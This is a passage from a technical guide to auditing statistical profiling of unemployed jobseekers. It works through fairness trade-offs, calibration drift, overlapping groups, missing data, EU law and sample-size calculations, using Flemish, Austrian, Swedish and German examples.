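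An average can still hide errors that cancel out, so it would be better to compare people with the same score. The two publications allow this for one narrow band, although neither of them does it. The 2018 report has full error tables for a cut-off at a 50 per cent risk, and the slides use a cut-off at 55. Subtracting one set of counts from the other leaves the people with a predicted risk between 50 and 55 per cent, roughly 20,600 without a migration background and 6,500 with one. About 54 per cent of the first group and 56 per cent of the second stayed out of work. (This assumes that "foreign origin" in the slides and "migration background" in the report refer to the same people. The base rates agree, and with the report's group sizes the slides' figures give exactly the 33.8 per cent flagged that the slides state.)

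The middle of that band is 52.5 per cent, so the model's predictions were about 1 point too low for one group and between 3 and 4 points too low for the other, much the same as on average. These errors are small compared with the 18-point gap between the groups' base rates. The model seems to have slightly underestimated the risk for migrants, whereas such models are usually suspected of exaggerating it.

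Correcting the error would make the audit's headline figure worse. If the service added 5 points to the predicted risk of everyone with a migration background and kept the cut-off at 55, it would also flag the people in that group whose predicted risk is now between 50 and 55. Five points is slightly too much, but the published tables give the counts for it. The group's false negative rate would fall from 31 to 22 per cent, so the service would reach more of the people who need help. Its false positive rate would rise from 39 to 51 per cent, or from 2.6 to 3.4 times the rate for the other group.

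### An identity that links the error rates

The measures pull against each other because they are all calculated from the same four counts. *p* is the base rate in a group of *N* people, so *pN* of them become long-term unemployed. The number correctly flagged is *pN* × (1 − false negative rate). For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who found work gives the false positive rate:

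false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

This equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova's study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It holds for any group, model and threshold, as long as the model correctly flags at least one person. If two groups have different base rates and the flags have the same precision in both, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

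The Flemish figures show how much each factor contributes. All the entries are calculated from the published tables.

| | Belgian origin | Foreign origin | Foreign ÷ Belgian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 0.82 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| (1 − precision)/precision | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 1 − false negative rate | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 39% | 2.6 |

The largest factor is the difference in base rates, which alone would roughly double the false positive rate. The second largest is that the model flags a much larger share of the jobseekers who stay out of work when they are of foreign origin, and flagging more people who need help usually means flagging more who don't. The flags for people of foreign origin are also more precise, which lowers the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates. If they had been only as precise as the others, that ratio would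 have been about 3.5.

An auditor can use the first factor to predict the gap in false positive rates. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their values of *p*/(1 − *p*). The table gives this ratio for four pairs of groups. The figures on defendants are Chouldechova's. The Swiss figures come from a 2003 sample of about 100,000 unemployed people. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) used this sample to simulate different ways of targeting support.

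| Groups compared | Base rates | Ratio of false positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flanders, with and without a migration background | 63.1% and 45.2% | 2.1 |
| Switzerland, non-citizens and citizens | 51.5% and 35.7% | 1.9 |
| US defendants, Black and white | 51% and 39% | 1.6 |
| Switzerland, women and men | 43.6% and 39.7% | 1.2 |

The news organisation ProPublica cited differences in error rates as evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Chouldechova showed that an instrument without predictive bias will produce such differences when groups reoffend at different rates. But she recognised that such an instrument can still do harm. If people flagged as high risk get harsher penalties, those penalties will fall more heavily on one group, whether or not the predictions are biased.

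The same caution applies to the Austrian system. Achterhold and colleagues found that it was biased by sex because it tended to wrongly put women in the group with good prospects, which gets less support. But women in their Vienna sample reached the seven-month employment target more often than men, so even a well-calibrated score would put more women in that group and very likely miss a larger share of the women who went on to need help. These women lose support whether or not the score is well calibrated, but a developer would need to know which is the case, because a miscalibrated score needs correcting, while an accurate one calls for a different threshold or policy.

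### Why balanced scores conflict with calibration

Chouldechova's equation concerns flags, and equal precision is not the same thing as calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). In terms of unemployment, they asked for three things at once:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
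- People who become long-term unemployed have the same average score in every group.
- People who find work have the same average score in every group.

No score can do all three unless the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts everyone's future perfectly.

The core of the proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them become long-term unemployed. The same is true at every other score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of the group's members who become long-term unemployed and *x* the average score of those who find work. Then

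*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

The last two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs too, so the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − *y* is zero. Then *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning everyone who becomes long-term unemployed had a score of 1 and everyone else had 0.

The conflict is large with the Flemish base rates. Suppose the scores are calibrated and people who stay out of work have an average predicted risk of 65 per cent in both groups. The average predicted risk for people who find work must then be about 29 per cent for those without a migration background and about 60 per cent for those with one.

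Desiere and colleagues came to a similar conclusion without a formal proof. They call this "statistical discrimination" and regard it as inherent in profiling models and unavoidable. The theorem only partly supports them, because it makes some gap between the groups unavoidable but sets no minimum size for it. Zezulka and Genin complain that theorems like these lend fairness research "an air of tragedy". They argue that the conflict is between different measures of a prediction, and that accurate predictions can still help a service reduce real inequality. That seems right, although it doesn't help someone who is about to start a job but is wrongly flagged and called in for a compulsory course.

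A large calibration error is a fault that the developers should fix. Whoever decides what happens when a jobseeker is flagged should also decide whether to accept the remaining gap in error rates.

### When the labour market changes

A model's risk scores are based on how often similar jobseekers became long-term unemployed in the past. In a recession, such jobseekers take longer to find work, so the scores become too low even though the model has not changed.

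The best evidence on this comes from Sweden. In *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023) used records of all unemployed people in the country to fit a separate model for each year from 1992 to 2016, predicting who would find a job within six months. They then used the other years' models to predict outcomes in 2006. Even models from distant years distinguished well between people who found work and those who didn't. But the level of risk changed substantially over the business cycle, and changes in who was unemployed did not explain its rise in recessions. Mueller and Spinnewijn conclude that adjusting a targeting algorithm over the cycle would bring little benefit.

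That conclusion suits a service such as Kentucky's, which uses only the ranking, but not one that applies a fixed cut-off or shows counsellors the percentage. Suppose the base rate rises from 15 to 25 per cent and everyone's odds of long-term unemployment, *q*/(1 − *q*), rise by the same factor. The factor is (0.25/0.75)/(0.15/0.85), or about 1.9. Someone with a score of 30 per cent now has a real risk of about 45 per cent, and a service with a cut-off of 40 per cent will overlook her.

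Adding labour market data to the model may help. Van Landeghem and colleagues note that the local unemployment rate can be a strong predictor. The 2018 Flemish model did not include the number of vacancies per jobseeker, and it reflected local conditions only indirectly, through where people lived, where they wanted to work and when they became unemployed. A sudden recession would hardly have affected its scores until VDAB retrained it.

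Drift can also affect groups differently. In Sweden, recessions lowered almost everyone's chances. The drop varied only modestly between people, but it was largest for workers with little education and low incomes. A score that was calibrated for both migrants and natives in good years may therefore underestimate migrants' risk more than natives' in a bad year, if a larger share of migrants have low-paid jobs. The overall calibration curve would not show this difference.

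Scores also go out of date during a single spell of unemployment. In 2006, newly unemployed Swedes had a 70 per cent chance of finding a job within six months, but those still unemployed after six months had a 55 per cent chance of finding one in the next six. Mueller and Spinnewijn attribute at least half of that decline, and perhaps as much as 84 per cent, to the people with the best prospects leaving first. So even if nobody's own chances get worse, the people still unemployed have a higher average risk than the whole group had on day one. An auditor should check calibration separately by how long people have been unemployed, and find out whether counsellors see an updated score or the one from registration.

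Policy changes that bring new groups onto the register, as in Flanders, have similar effects. Desiere and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, when the Flemish service had no historical data on some groups it hoped to include, such as refugees and other newcomers.

Using the score can also change the outcomes. Zezulka and Genin draw on a result by Mishler and Dalmasso that a score which satisfies sufficiency before a service starts using it will no longer do so afterwards if its use changes who gets which support. Suppose 60 per cent of migrants and natives with a score of 60 used to become long-term unemployed. The service now sends all of them on a course that halves the risk for natives but does nothing for migrants, because the teaching is only in the national language. At the same score, 30 per cent of natives and 60 per cent of migrants now become long-term unemployed. The score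 still correctly predicts what would happen without the course, so the service needs to fix the course rather than the score.

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration means adjusting the scores to fit recent outcomes without building a new model. The simplest version changes only the intercept, raising or lowering everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the recession example. A fuller version fits both the intercept and the slope to recent cases and replaces each score with the risk on the fitted line. The slope matters because scores from a good year may be too spread out as well as too low for a recession. In the Swedish data, risks lay closer together in recessions than in good times. With many cases, the service can instead replace each score with the share of people in its bin who became long-term unemployed.

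Recalibrating with a fitted line keeps the scores in the same order as long as the slope is positive, and using bins that rise steadily at most creates ties. So recalibration can't fix a model that ranks people badly, and the service needs a new one. Whoever makes the correction should test it on people who registered later than those used to fit it. In a sudden recession, the first corrections will arrive late because the service has to wait for the outcomes. Until then, a temporary adjustment based on how many people find work in the first three months may be better than nothing.

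A single correction for everybody can't repair a difference between groups. If the model is right about natives and 4 points too low for migrants, adding 1 or 2 points to every score makes natives' scores too high and still leaves migrants' scores too low. Correcting each group separately works, but the service then has to use origin to calculate a person's score, which may be unlawful and will certainly be controversial. A less direct remedy is to leave origin out and add the missing information that makes the model misjudge the group, such as whether an employer recognises a foreign diploma.

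Once a score is in use, recalibrating it to new outcomes can also make people helped by a course look lower-risk than they would be without it. Training a model on such records causes the same problem. The service should recalibrate to an estimate of what would have happened without support, if it has the records to make one.

### Groups that overlap

A score can be calibrated for each of two groups separately but wrong for the people who belong to both. Suppose 400 people all have a score of 40 per cent.

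| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natives | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Migrants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40% |
| Both origins | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The cells show how many people became long-term unemployed. An auditor who checked men, women, natives and migrants separately would find no error. Yet the model underestimates the risk for migrant women and native men by 10 points, and overestimates it for native women and migrant men by the same amount. With a cut-off of 45 per cent, it would flag none of the migrant women, although half of them become long-term unemployed.

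Multicalibration is a stricter condition that deals with this. The auditor or developer first lists groups, which may overlap, and chooses a tolerance, α. In each group, the people with a given score must have an average real risk within α of that score. The condition allows exceptions for a small share of each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea. Its title refers to groups that a computer can pick out from the data with a reasonably simple rule, such as women over 50 with little education, even if nobody has thought of them as a group before.

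A developer can achieve multicalibration with a program that repeatedly looks for a group and a range of scores where the average error is larger than α, then shifts those people's scores by the error. A shift for one group may increase the error for another, but each shift brings the scores as a whole closer to the real risks, so the process ends. In the example, it would raise the scores of migrant women and native men to 50 per cent and lower the others to 30 per cent.

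*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. Multicalibration can also leave the predictions nearly as useful as before. This result is much more encouraging than the theorems about error rates, but those theorems still apply. If migrant women have a higher base rate of long-term unemployment, they will still have a higher false positive rate under most thresholds, however well the model is calibrated for them.

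The practical difficulty is that the groups must be large. Two sexes, five categories of origin, four age bands and two categories of disability make 80 combinations, and dividing each into ten score bins gives 800 cells. Even the 288,765 people in the Flemish data would average only about 360 per cell, and many cells would have far fewer. A more sensible audit would choose a dozen or so combinations in advance, based on which people the service is most likely to misjudge, and publish the calibration curve for each with the number of people behind every point.

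## Auditing with incomplete records and small samples

The Flemish calibration figures are based on 288,765 people whose origin the researchers knew. Most auditors have far less data. Employment services' records lack much of what determines whether someone finds a job, and they often lack the characteristics an auditor wants to compare. A survey can fill some of these gaps, but usually only for a small number of people. When Achterhold and colleagues tested AMAS on young jobseekers in Vienna, they had to combine incomplete records with a survey, and their main finding, about women, depends on about 20 people.

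### What the records leave out

Employment services keep records mainly to pay benefits and check who is entitled to them, so the records cover insured jobs and earlier spells of unemployment in detail but little else. The German data omit self-employment and civil service jobs, which distorts the model's inputs as well as its outcome label. For example, a woman who ran a café for ten years looks like someone who hasn't worked for ten years.

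Work abroad goes missing from the records in the same way. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives the coefficients of the main AMAS model, which show how much this could matter. The model puts the chance of reaching the seven-month target at 52 per cent for a healthy young Austrian man in a good local labour market who has only compulsory schooling, has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not registered as unemployed in that time. If he had worked for less than three-quarters of the time, his chance would be 35 per cent. A man who had spent those years working in Serbia would lose the same 17 percentage points if the service counted the blank years as years without work.

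The developers avoided this by using the main model only for people with a complete social insurance record for the previous 48 months, and the separate models for everyone else. This spares the man from Serbia the penalty but still gives him no credit for his experience.

These separate models could produce very different results. In Vienna, AMAS placed 29 per cent of the cases with fragmented records in its low-chance group and almost none in its high-chance group. Among people with complete records across Austria, the shares were 4 and 32 per cent. Some of this difference surely reflects real differences in job prospects, since 89 per cent of the low-chance predictions for the Vienna group were correct. But the gaps in the records probably also prevented the model from identifying some people with much better prospects than the rest.

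AMAS reduced health to a yes-or-no input. It counted care duties only for women, so it recorded none for a single father, and it had no input for motivation. People whose records are too incomplete to score, as in the Flemish "black" group, drop out of any audit of the scores. An auditor should at least count them by sex, age and origin.

### How much each kind of data adds

Sweden's registers are unusually detailed, so researchers can remove data from a model and see how much worse it predicts. Mueller and Spinnewijn did this for people aged 25 to 54 who became unemployed in 2006. They combined the employment service's records with registers of income, benefits, education, migration and employers, and predicted who would leave unemployment within six months.

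Their measure is R², the squared correlation between predictions and actual outcomes, for people whose records they had not used to fit the model. It is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones, but it is usually low for a yes-or-no outcome. If people's real chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a model that predicted each person's chance exactly would still reach only 0.33.

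| Data | R² when added in this order | R² when added alone to the basic facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts: age, sex, education, family, citizenship | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Income from work | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Other income | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| Employment and benefit history | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| Income in earlier years | 0.132 | 0.092 |
| Migration history | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| Industry | 0.139 | 0.085 |
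| Municipality | 0.136 | 0.064 |

The basic facts achieve less than half of what the full model does. Adding the employment and benefit history alone recovers nearly all of the difference. Most of that gain comes from the year before the person became unemployed, so even a short history is worth having. (The small drop in the last row is probably noise.)

These results suggest that predictions are much less accurate for people who have just arrived in the country, because the service lacks the most useful data on them. A calibration check may not reveal this. The Swedish predictions stayed close to the real rates in every subgroup tested, including 144 combinations of income, sex, citizenship and time on benefits, but calibration doesn't show how well they ranked people within each subgroup. An auditor should therefore also measure ranking within subgroups, and compare people with complete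 and incomplete records.

Once the model had the employment history, further registers added little. Adding previous occupation raised R² by about 5 per cent of its value, as did adding the level of unemployment benefit. Wealth added 1 per cent, and men's intelligence test scores from military enlistment added nothing. The choice of method mattered even less, as a simple linear model did slightly better than the combination of machine learning methods.

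Even so, the registers don't capture some lasting differences between people. Many people in the data had been unemployed more than once, and their outcomes were more alike from one spell to the next than the register data could explain. Mueller and Spinnewijn estimate that these hidden differences are about half as large as the ones the data capture. Health may account for some of them. Adding an index of mental health raised R² by 23 per cent in a small survey sample, although the sample was too small to rule out overfitting.

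Motivation is another gap in the records, and services could ask about it. Szabo's master's thesis, *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market* (2022), used the same Vienna survey as Achterhold's team. The survey included questions about attitudes, personality and behaviour. Models limited to AMAS's inputs for young people were 60 to 63 per cent accurate, while the best model with a broad mix of survey answers reached 67 per cent. Models using only attitudes or only personality predicted poorly. The test covered 160 people, so the gain over the best AMAS-style model is about six people, and the margin of error on the 67 per cent is 7 points either way. Some of the more useful questions were about alcohol and computer games, and jobseekers might not answer these honestly if their answers affected their support.

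### When the protected attribute is missing

Many services record nationality but not ethnic origin. Nationality is a poor substitute because it groups the Austrian-born daughter of Turkish immigrants with other Austrians, and a newly arrived German graduate with a refugee. Foreign nationals may also have better prospects than citizens. In the Vienna survey, nearly half of jobseekers from other EU countries reached the seven-month target, compared with about a third of all participants.

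Suppose 1,000 people found work. Of these, 300 were of foreign origin, including 120 foreign nationals and 180 citizens. The model had wrongly flagged 30 of the foreign nationals, 90 of the citizens of foreign origin and 105 of the other 700 people, all of them citizens. The false positive rate is 40 per cent for people of foreign origin and 15 per cent for everyone else. But it is 25 per cent for foreign nationals and 22 per cent for citizens, so an auditor who had only nationality would see almost no gap.

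The best remedy is usually to link registers. The employment service sends its scores and outcomes to the national statistics office, which adds the countries of birth of each person and their parents and returns only the four counts for each group, so the auditor never learns anyone's origin. But people whose records can't be matched, often recent arrivals, drop out of the data, so the auditor should compare how often matched and unmatched people are flagged. Statistics offices also tend to withhold very small counts to protect privacy, which removes the groups that are hardest to study.

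A survey can ask people how they describe their own ethnic origin, which a register of birthplaces can't show. But many people skip questions or don't take part at all. Of Szabo's 1,133 participants, only 710 answered everything needed for the broad mix of 32 inputs. If people who distrust the service are less likely to answer, the survey may miss those with most reason to complain.

If no one can link the data on who was flagged to the data on who is of foreign origin, an auditor can still calculate limits on how many people are both. If *f* of *n* people were flagged and *m* are of foreign origin, the number who are both is at least *f* + *m* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *f* and *m*. For 1,000 people who found work, of whom 200 were flagged and 300 are of foreign origin, the limits are 0 and 200, which are too wide to be useful. The limits can be narrower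 if the service records native language and an anonymous survey shows how many speakers of each language are of foreign origin.

| People who found work | Total | Flagged | Foreign origin | Flagged and of foreign origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other native language | 250 | 110 | 240 | 100 to 110 |
| National language | 750 | 90 | 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 to 170 |

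The false positive rate is now between 33 and 57 per cent for people of foreign origin and between 4 and 14 per cent for the others. The gap is at least 19 points and at most 52. The auditor still doesn't know its size, but knows that it exists and which group it affects, without having any individual's origin. (The survey has its own margin of error, which widens the limits.)

A common shortcut is to give each person a probability of being of foreign origin, here 96 per cent for speakers of another language and 8 per cent for the rest, and to split them between the two groups in those proportions. This gives a single gap of 25 points, which is correct only if, among people with the same native language, being flagged is unrelated to origin. Auditors are often trying to find out whether that is true, so it is more honest to report the limits on the gap.

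### What European law allows

Data protection law is strict about checks for ethnic bias but doesn't forbid them, although services sometimes say it does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a service that already holds them needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as its public task, to compare error rates. Country of birth is less certain, because the EU's Court of Justice reads the categories broadly and may include data that indirectly reveal something sensitive.

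The most useful exceptions for an audit are explicit consent, research, statistics and substantial public interest. Explicit consent suits a survey. The other three need a basis in EU or national law, so what an auditor may do differs between countries.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of data exceptionally, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A score that helps decide who gets public support probably counts as high-risk. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the data, control and document access, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

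The ban on passing data to others makes it difficult for an independent auditor to rely on this permission, so the service may have to run the auditor's code itself or use the research exception. The permission also requires the service to delete the data, so it may need to collect them again for the next audit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a permission that would also cover other AI systems and the organisations using them, so an auditor should check which version is in force.

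### Rebuilding AMAS for young people in Vienna

AMAS put people in the low-chance group if they had less than a 25 per cent chance of reaching the 24-month target. That target didn't apply to young adults, so the model could only put them in the high-chance group, if their score was above 66 per cent, or in the middle group with full support.

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the young-adult model from published figures and applied it to survey data from Vienna. The survey covered 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who had registered as jobseekers in the city between April and September 2014. The researchers had access to participants' employment records and used the 678 participants under 25. Vienna had 25,305 registered unemployed people aged 18 to 28 in the second half of 2014, according to *Jung und auf der Suche nach Arbeit in Wien*, a report on the survey.

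The researchers had to approximate some inputs. The records had no health data, so the researchers used participants' answers about whether a health problem limited their daily life. The AMAS documents didn't define care duties in detail, so they counted every woman with at least one child as having them. The employment service might have recorded both differently. The published coefficients are also a simplification, because AMAS calculated its scores by grouping people with the same characteristics and counting how many in each group had found work.

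The researchers used 70 per cent of the sample to train other models and tested on the remaining 30 per cent, about 204 people. They count finding work as the positive result, but here a positive is anyone the model didn't rate as high chance. The paper gives only rates, but the following counts reproduce all its rates for the AMAS model at this threshold. Slightly different counts might also fit.

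| | Women | Men | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the seven-month target | 53 | 83 | 136 |
| of whom rated high chance | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reached the target | 33 | 35 | 68 |
| of whom rated high chance | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False negative rate | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 76% | 94% | 85% |

The model was 67 per cent accurate. Rating nobody as high chance would have been just as accurate. It would have been right about the 136 people who missed the target, and the model was right about the same number in total because ten of its high-chance ratings were correct and ten were wrong.

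Only half of the 20 people the model rated as high chance reached the target, compared with 73 per cent in the official documentation of 2020. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this small sample runs from 30 to 70 per cent. If the true figure were 73 per cent, ten or fewer of the 20 would reach the target only about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers found similar results when they applied the model to all 678 people, so it probably performed worse on this group than documented.

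The main finding was that, among people who missed the target, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to get a high-chance rating and so lose priority for support. A logistic regression that the researchers trained on the survey data had a larger gap, 23 points, and was 69 per cent accurate, so it classified four or five more people correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers weighted the training data so that both outcomes counted equally, which raised the regression's scores. At a base rate like this one, a score of 66 per cent from such a model corresponds to a real chance of about 50 per cent, so the regression gave roughly twice as many people a high-chance rating.

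It is also uncertain whether a wrong rating would have harmed these women. In training slides for its staff, the Austrian employment service (AMS, 2020) explained that advisers made the final decision except in certain cases, such as when one of its rules set the group, for example for young people. If a rule already gave these women full support, the score would have made little difference.

### How much ten women can prove

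All ten people whom the model wrongly rated as high chance were women. If five of them had found 90 days of work, the gap would have been about 10 points instead of 19. To find out how far chance could have moved the result, an auditor calculates a confidence interval for the difference between two proportions:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' error rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people used to calculate them. These are the 53 women and 83 men who missed the target, not all 86 women and 118 men in the test. With error rates of 18.9 per cent for women and zero for men, the gap is 19 percentage points, plus or minus 10.5, giving an interval from 8 to 29 points.

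The formula understates the uncertainty here because the observed error rate for men is zero, which makes its term under the root zero too, as if the real rate were known to be zero. Finding no errors among 83 men is compatible with a real rate of up to about 4 per cent. Newcombe's method allows for this and gives an interval of 9 to 31 points.

Even with a small sample, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors were unrelated to sex, the probability that all ten would fall on women would be about 1 in 22,000. But the gap could be 10 points or 30, and its size matters to a ministry deciding how urgently to act. The evidence for a gap in false positive rates is weaker. Among people who reached the target, men were about 19 points less likely than women to get a high-chance rating, but the interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 36 points.

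The AMAS coefficients came from other data, so the test could have included all 678 people. Comparing women and men in the whole sample would have narrowed the interval by almost half. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO, 2022) has rebuilt the service's profiling with data for 2014 to 2017, so a national comparison should also be possible.

### Why being a woman lowers one score and raises another

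Critics attacked AMAS because its main model lowered women's scores, yet the test in Vienna found that AMAS overrated women. Both are correct, because the main model and the model tested in Vienna have different coefficients. The table shows how each model scores people who are otherwise identical to a man with a 50 per cent chance.

| | Main model | Young-adult model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 50% | 50% |
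| Woman without care duties | 47% | 55% |
| Woman with care duties | 43% | 30% |

The developers fitted each model to a different group of people. Young women in the survey reached the target more often than young men, so a positive coefficient for women is consistent with the survey outcomes. Only women without children get the full increase, and they are probably the large majority at that age. If more than about 19 per cent of the young women had care duties, women would have a lower average sum of coefficients than otherwise similar men.

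The models also have different inputs. According to Szabo, the young-adult model leaves out nationality and employment history. If young men's work records are more fragmented than young women's, the coefficient for sex will reflect some of that difference. In the main model, which includes employment history, the coefficient compares women and men with similar records.

An auditor cannot tell who loses support from the sign of the coefficient alone. Holl and colleagues report that the main model put 39 per cent of men's cases and 21 per cent of women's in the high-chance group at the start of unemployment, and 3 and 5 per cent in the low-chance group. That leaves about 58 per cent of men's cases and 74 per cent of women's in the middle group, which received full support. The lower scores moved some women from the high-chance group into the middle group, where they gained support, and others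 from the middle group into the low-chance group, where they lost it.

Sex itself probably explains only a small part of this gap, since its coefficient changes nobody's chance by more than 4 points. Work history matters much more. A man with a 52 per cent chance and no earlier spells of unemployment would have an 89 per cent chance if he had registered in at least three of the past four years, provided the spells were short, he had joined no programmes and he had worked most of the time. This pattern is typical of seasonal workers whose employers take them back every year. If more men than women have such jobs, removing sex from the model would leave most of the gap.

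### Which logarithm

The reconstruction may have used the wrong logarithms, which could change its results. The official documentation of 2020 gives odds ratios for the young-adult model, the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of finding work. A logistic regression needs the natural logarithms of these factors, but Achterhold and colleagues write in a note to their paper that they took base-10 logarithms, which are 2.3 times smaller.

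If they did, and then used the results as ordinary coefficients, every score would be too close to 50 per cent. Someone whose coefficients add up to 0.5 would score 62 per cent and be placed in the middle group, when they should score 76 per cent and be in the high-chance group. The correct cut-off for the high-chance group would be a sum of 0.29 instead of 0.66. With that cut-off, more people would count as high chance, and the accuracy, the precision and the gap between women and men would all need recalculating.

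The note is probably a slip. The main model certainly uses natural logarithms, since its documentation converts a sum of 0.10 into 52 per cent, where base 10 would give 56. The sizes of the young-adult coefficients suggest that they are natural logarithms too. The coefficient for vocational school is 1.10, which means that this schooling triples a young person's odds of finding work if the logarithm is natural, but multiplies them by 12.6 if it is base 10. In the main model, an apprenticeship or vocational school multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Health problems multiply the odds by 0.51 in the main model, and in the young-adult model by 0.44 with natural logarithms or 0.15 with base 10.

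This is plausible but not proven, and checking it is simple. If the 2020 documentation gives an odds ratio of about 3.0 for vocational school, the note is wrong and the results stand, but if it gives 12.6, they don't. Researchers who publish a reconstruction should print the original figures next to the converted ones so that readers can check the conversion themselves.

### How many people an audit needs

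An auditor can work out before starting whether the data are large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two error rates at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. For false negative rates, only people who became long-term unemployed count. The table assumes a base rate of 15 per cent, as in Germany, and a group that makes up 2 per cent of jobseekers, which might be women over 50 from outside the EU.

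| False negative rates to tell apart | Long-term unemployed people needed in each group | Registrations needed in each group | Registrations needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 530 | 27,000 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 1,900 | 97,000 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 7,300 | 360,000 |

If the auditor compares the small group with a much larger one, fewer people from the small group are needed, about 165 instead of 290 in the middle row. Even so, auditors can detect moderate gaps for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once only with a national register. The Vienna survey was too small for this, because splitting the 53 women who missed the target by nationality and health would leave perhaps ten in some groups. If the model got two of those ten wrong, the real error rate could be anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent.

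AMAS itself had this problem. Its main model sorted people by sex, age, nationality, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history and region into 81,000 possible cells. Holl and colleagues used 440,000 cases, all from cells with at least ten cases. Those cases can fill at most 44,000 cells, so at least 37,000 cells had fewer than ten. Even a score based on ten cases is imprecise. If seven of ten people in a cell found work, the score would be 70 per cent and everybody in that cell would count as high chance, but the 95 per cent interval for the real figure runs from 40 to 89 per cent. If six had found work, everybody in the cell would be in the middle group.

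Counting spells of unemployment instead of people makes a sample look larger than it is. In the German data, each person has about two spells, and someone the model misjudges once is likely to be misjudged again. If the errors for a person's two spells have a correlation of 0.3, the true interval is about 14 per cent wider than the formula gives. The auditor can avoid this by resampling. They draw people at random from the data, allowing repeats and keeping all of each person's spells together, then recalculate the gap, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the interval.

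Combining several years of data helps with small groups, as long as the service used the same version of the model throughout. Auditors can also pull each small group's estimated error rate towards the overall rate, more strongly the fewer people it has. If the model missed 4 of 10 people in a group and 20 per cent of people overall, this might give an estimate of 24 per cent for the group. The adjustment reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a genuinely high error rate in a small group, so the audit should also report the raw counts.

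Testing many groups can turn up differences that are due to chance. An auditor who compares 40 groups with the average at the 5% level can expect about two "significant" differences even if the model treats all the groups alike. A difference that isn't significant may still be large. For a group of ten people, a result of "no significant difference" gives almost no information about how the model treats them, and readers can see this only if the audit reports a confidence interval.

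## Testing how modelling choices change the result

An audit's result depends partly on the developers' decisions, such as how many years of records to train on, which kind of model to fit, whether to include nationality and how many people to flag. Each decision had an equally defensible alternative. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance, but not how much it depends on these decisions. An auditor who tests one model at one threshold therefore can't tell whether a gap between groups would remain if the developers had chosen differently.

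### Laying out the grid

The auditor can find out by building the alternatives and testing them all.

1. List every decision that lies between the raw records and the flag.
2. For each decision, write down the options that a competent developer could have defended before seeing any results.
3. Combine the options, so that each row of the grid is a complete recipe for flagging people.
4. Apply every recipe to the same test cases and calculate the same measures for each group.
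5. Compare recipes that differ in only one decision, to see which decisions move the result.

The number of recipes in a grid grows quickly as decisions are added. Four types of model, two training periods, two sets of inputs and three thresholds make 48 recipes. Adding three outcome labels and two ways of filling in missing values would make 288. If that is too many, the auditor can start from the recipe the service uses and change one decision at a time, although this misses effects that appear only when two decisions change together. An auditor who has only a file of scores and outcomes can't refit the model but can still vary the threshold, the test period, the groups and the measures.

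### The German grid

Kern and colleagues ran the fullest audit of this kind, on a 2 per cent random sample of the German employment agency's records. The sample covers 643,690 unemployment spells of 303,724 people, and 15.2 per cent of the spells lasted more than a year. Germany relies on caseworkers to profile jobseekers, so the researchers tested systems the agency could build rather than one it uses.

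The researchers turned each person's history into 157 predictors, such as age, education, the wage in the last job and total time on benefits, using only facts known by the day the spell began. They then varied four things:

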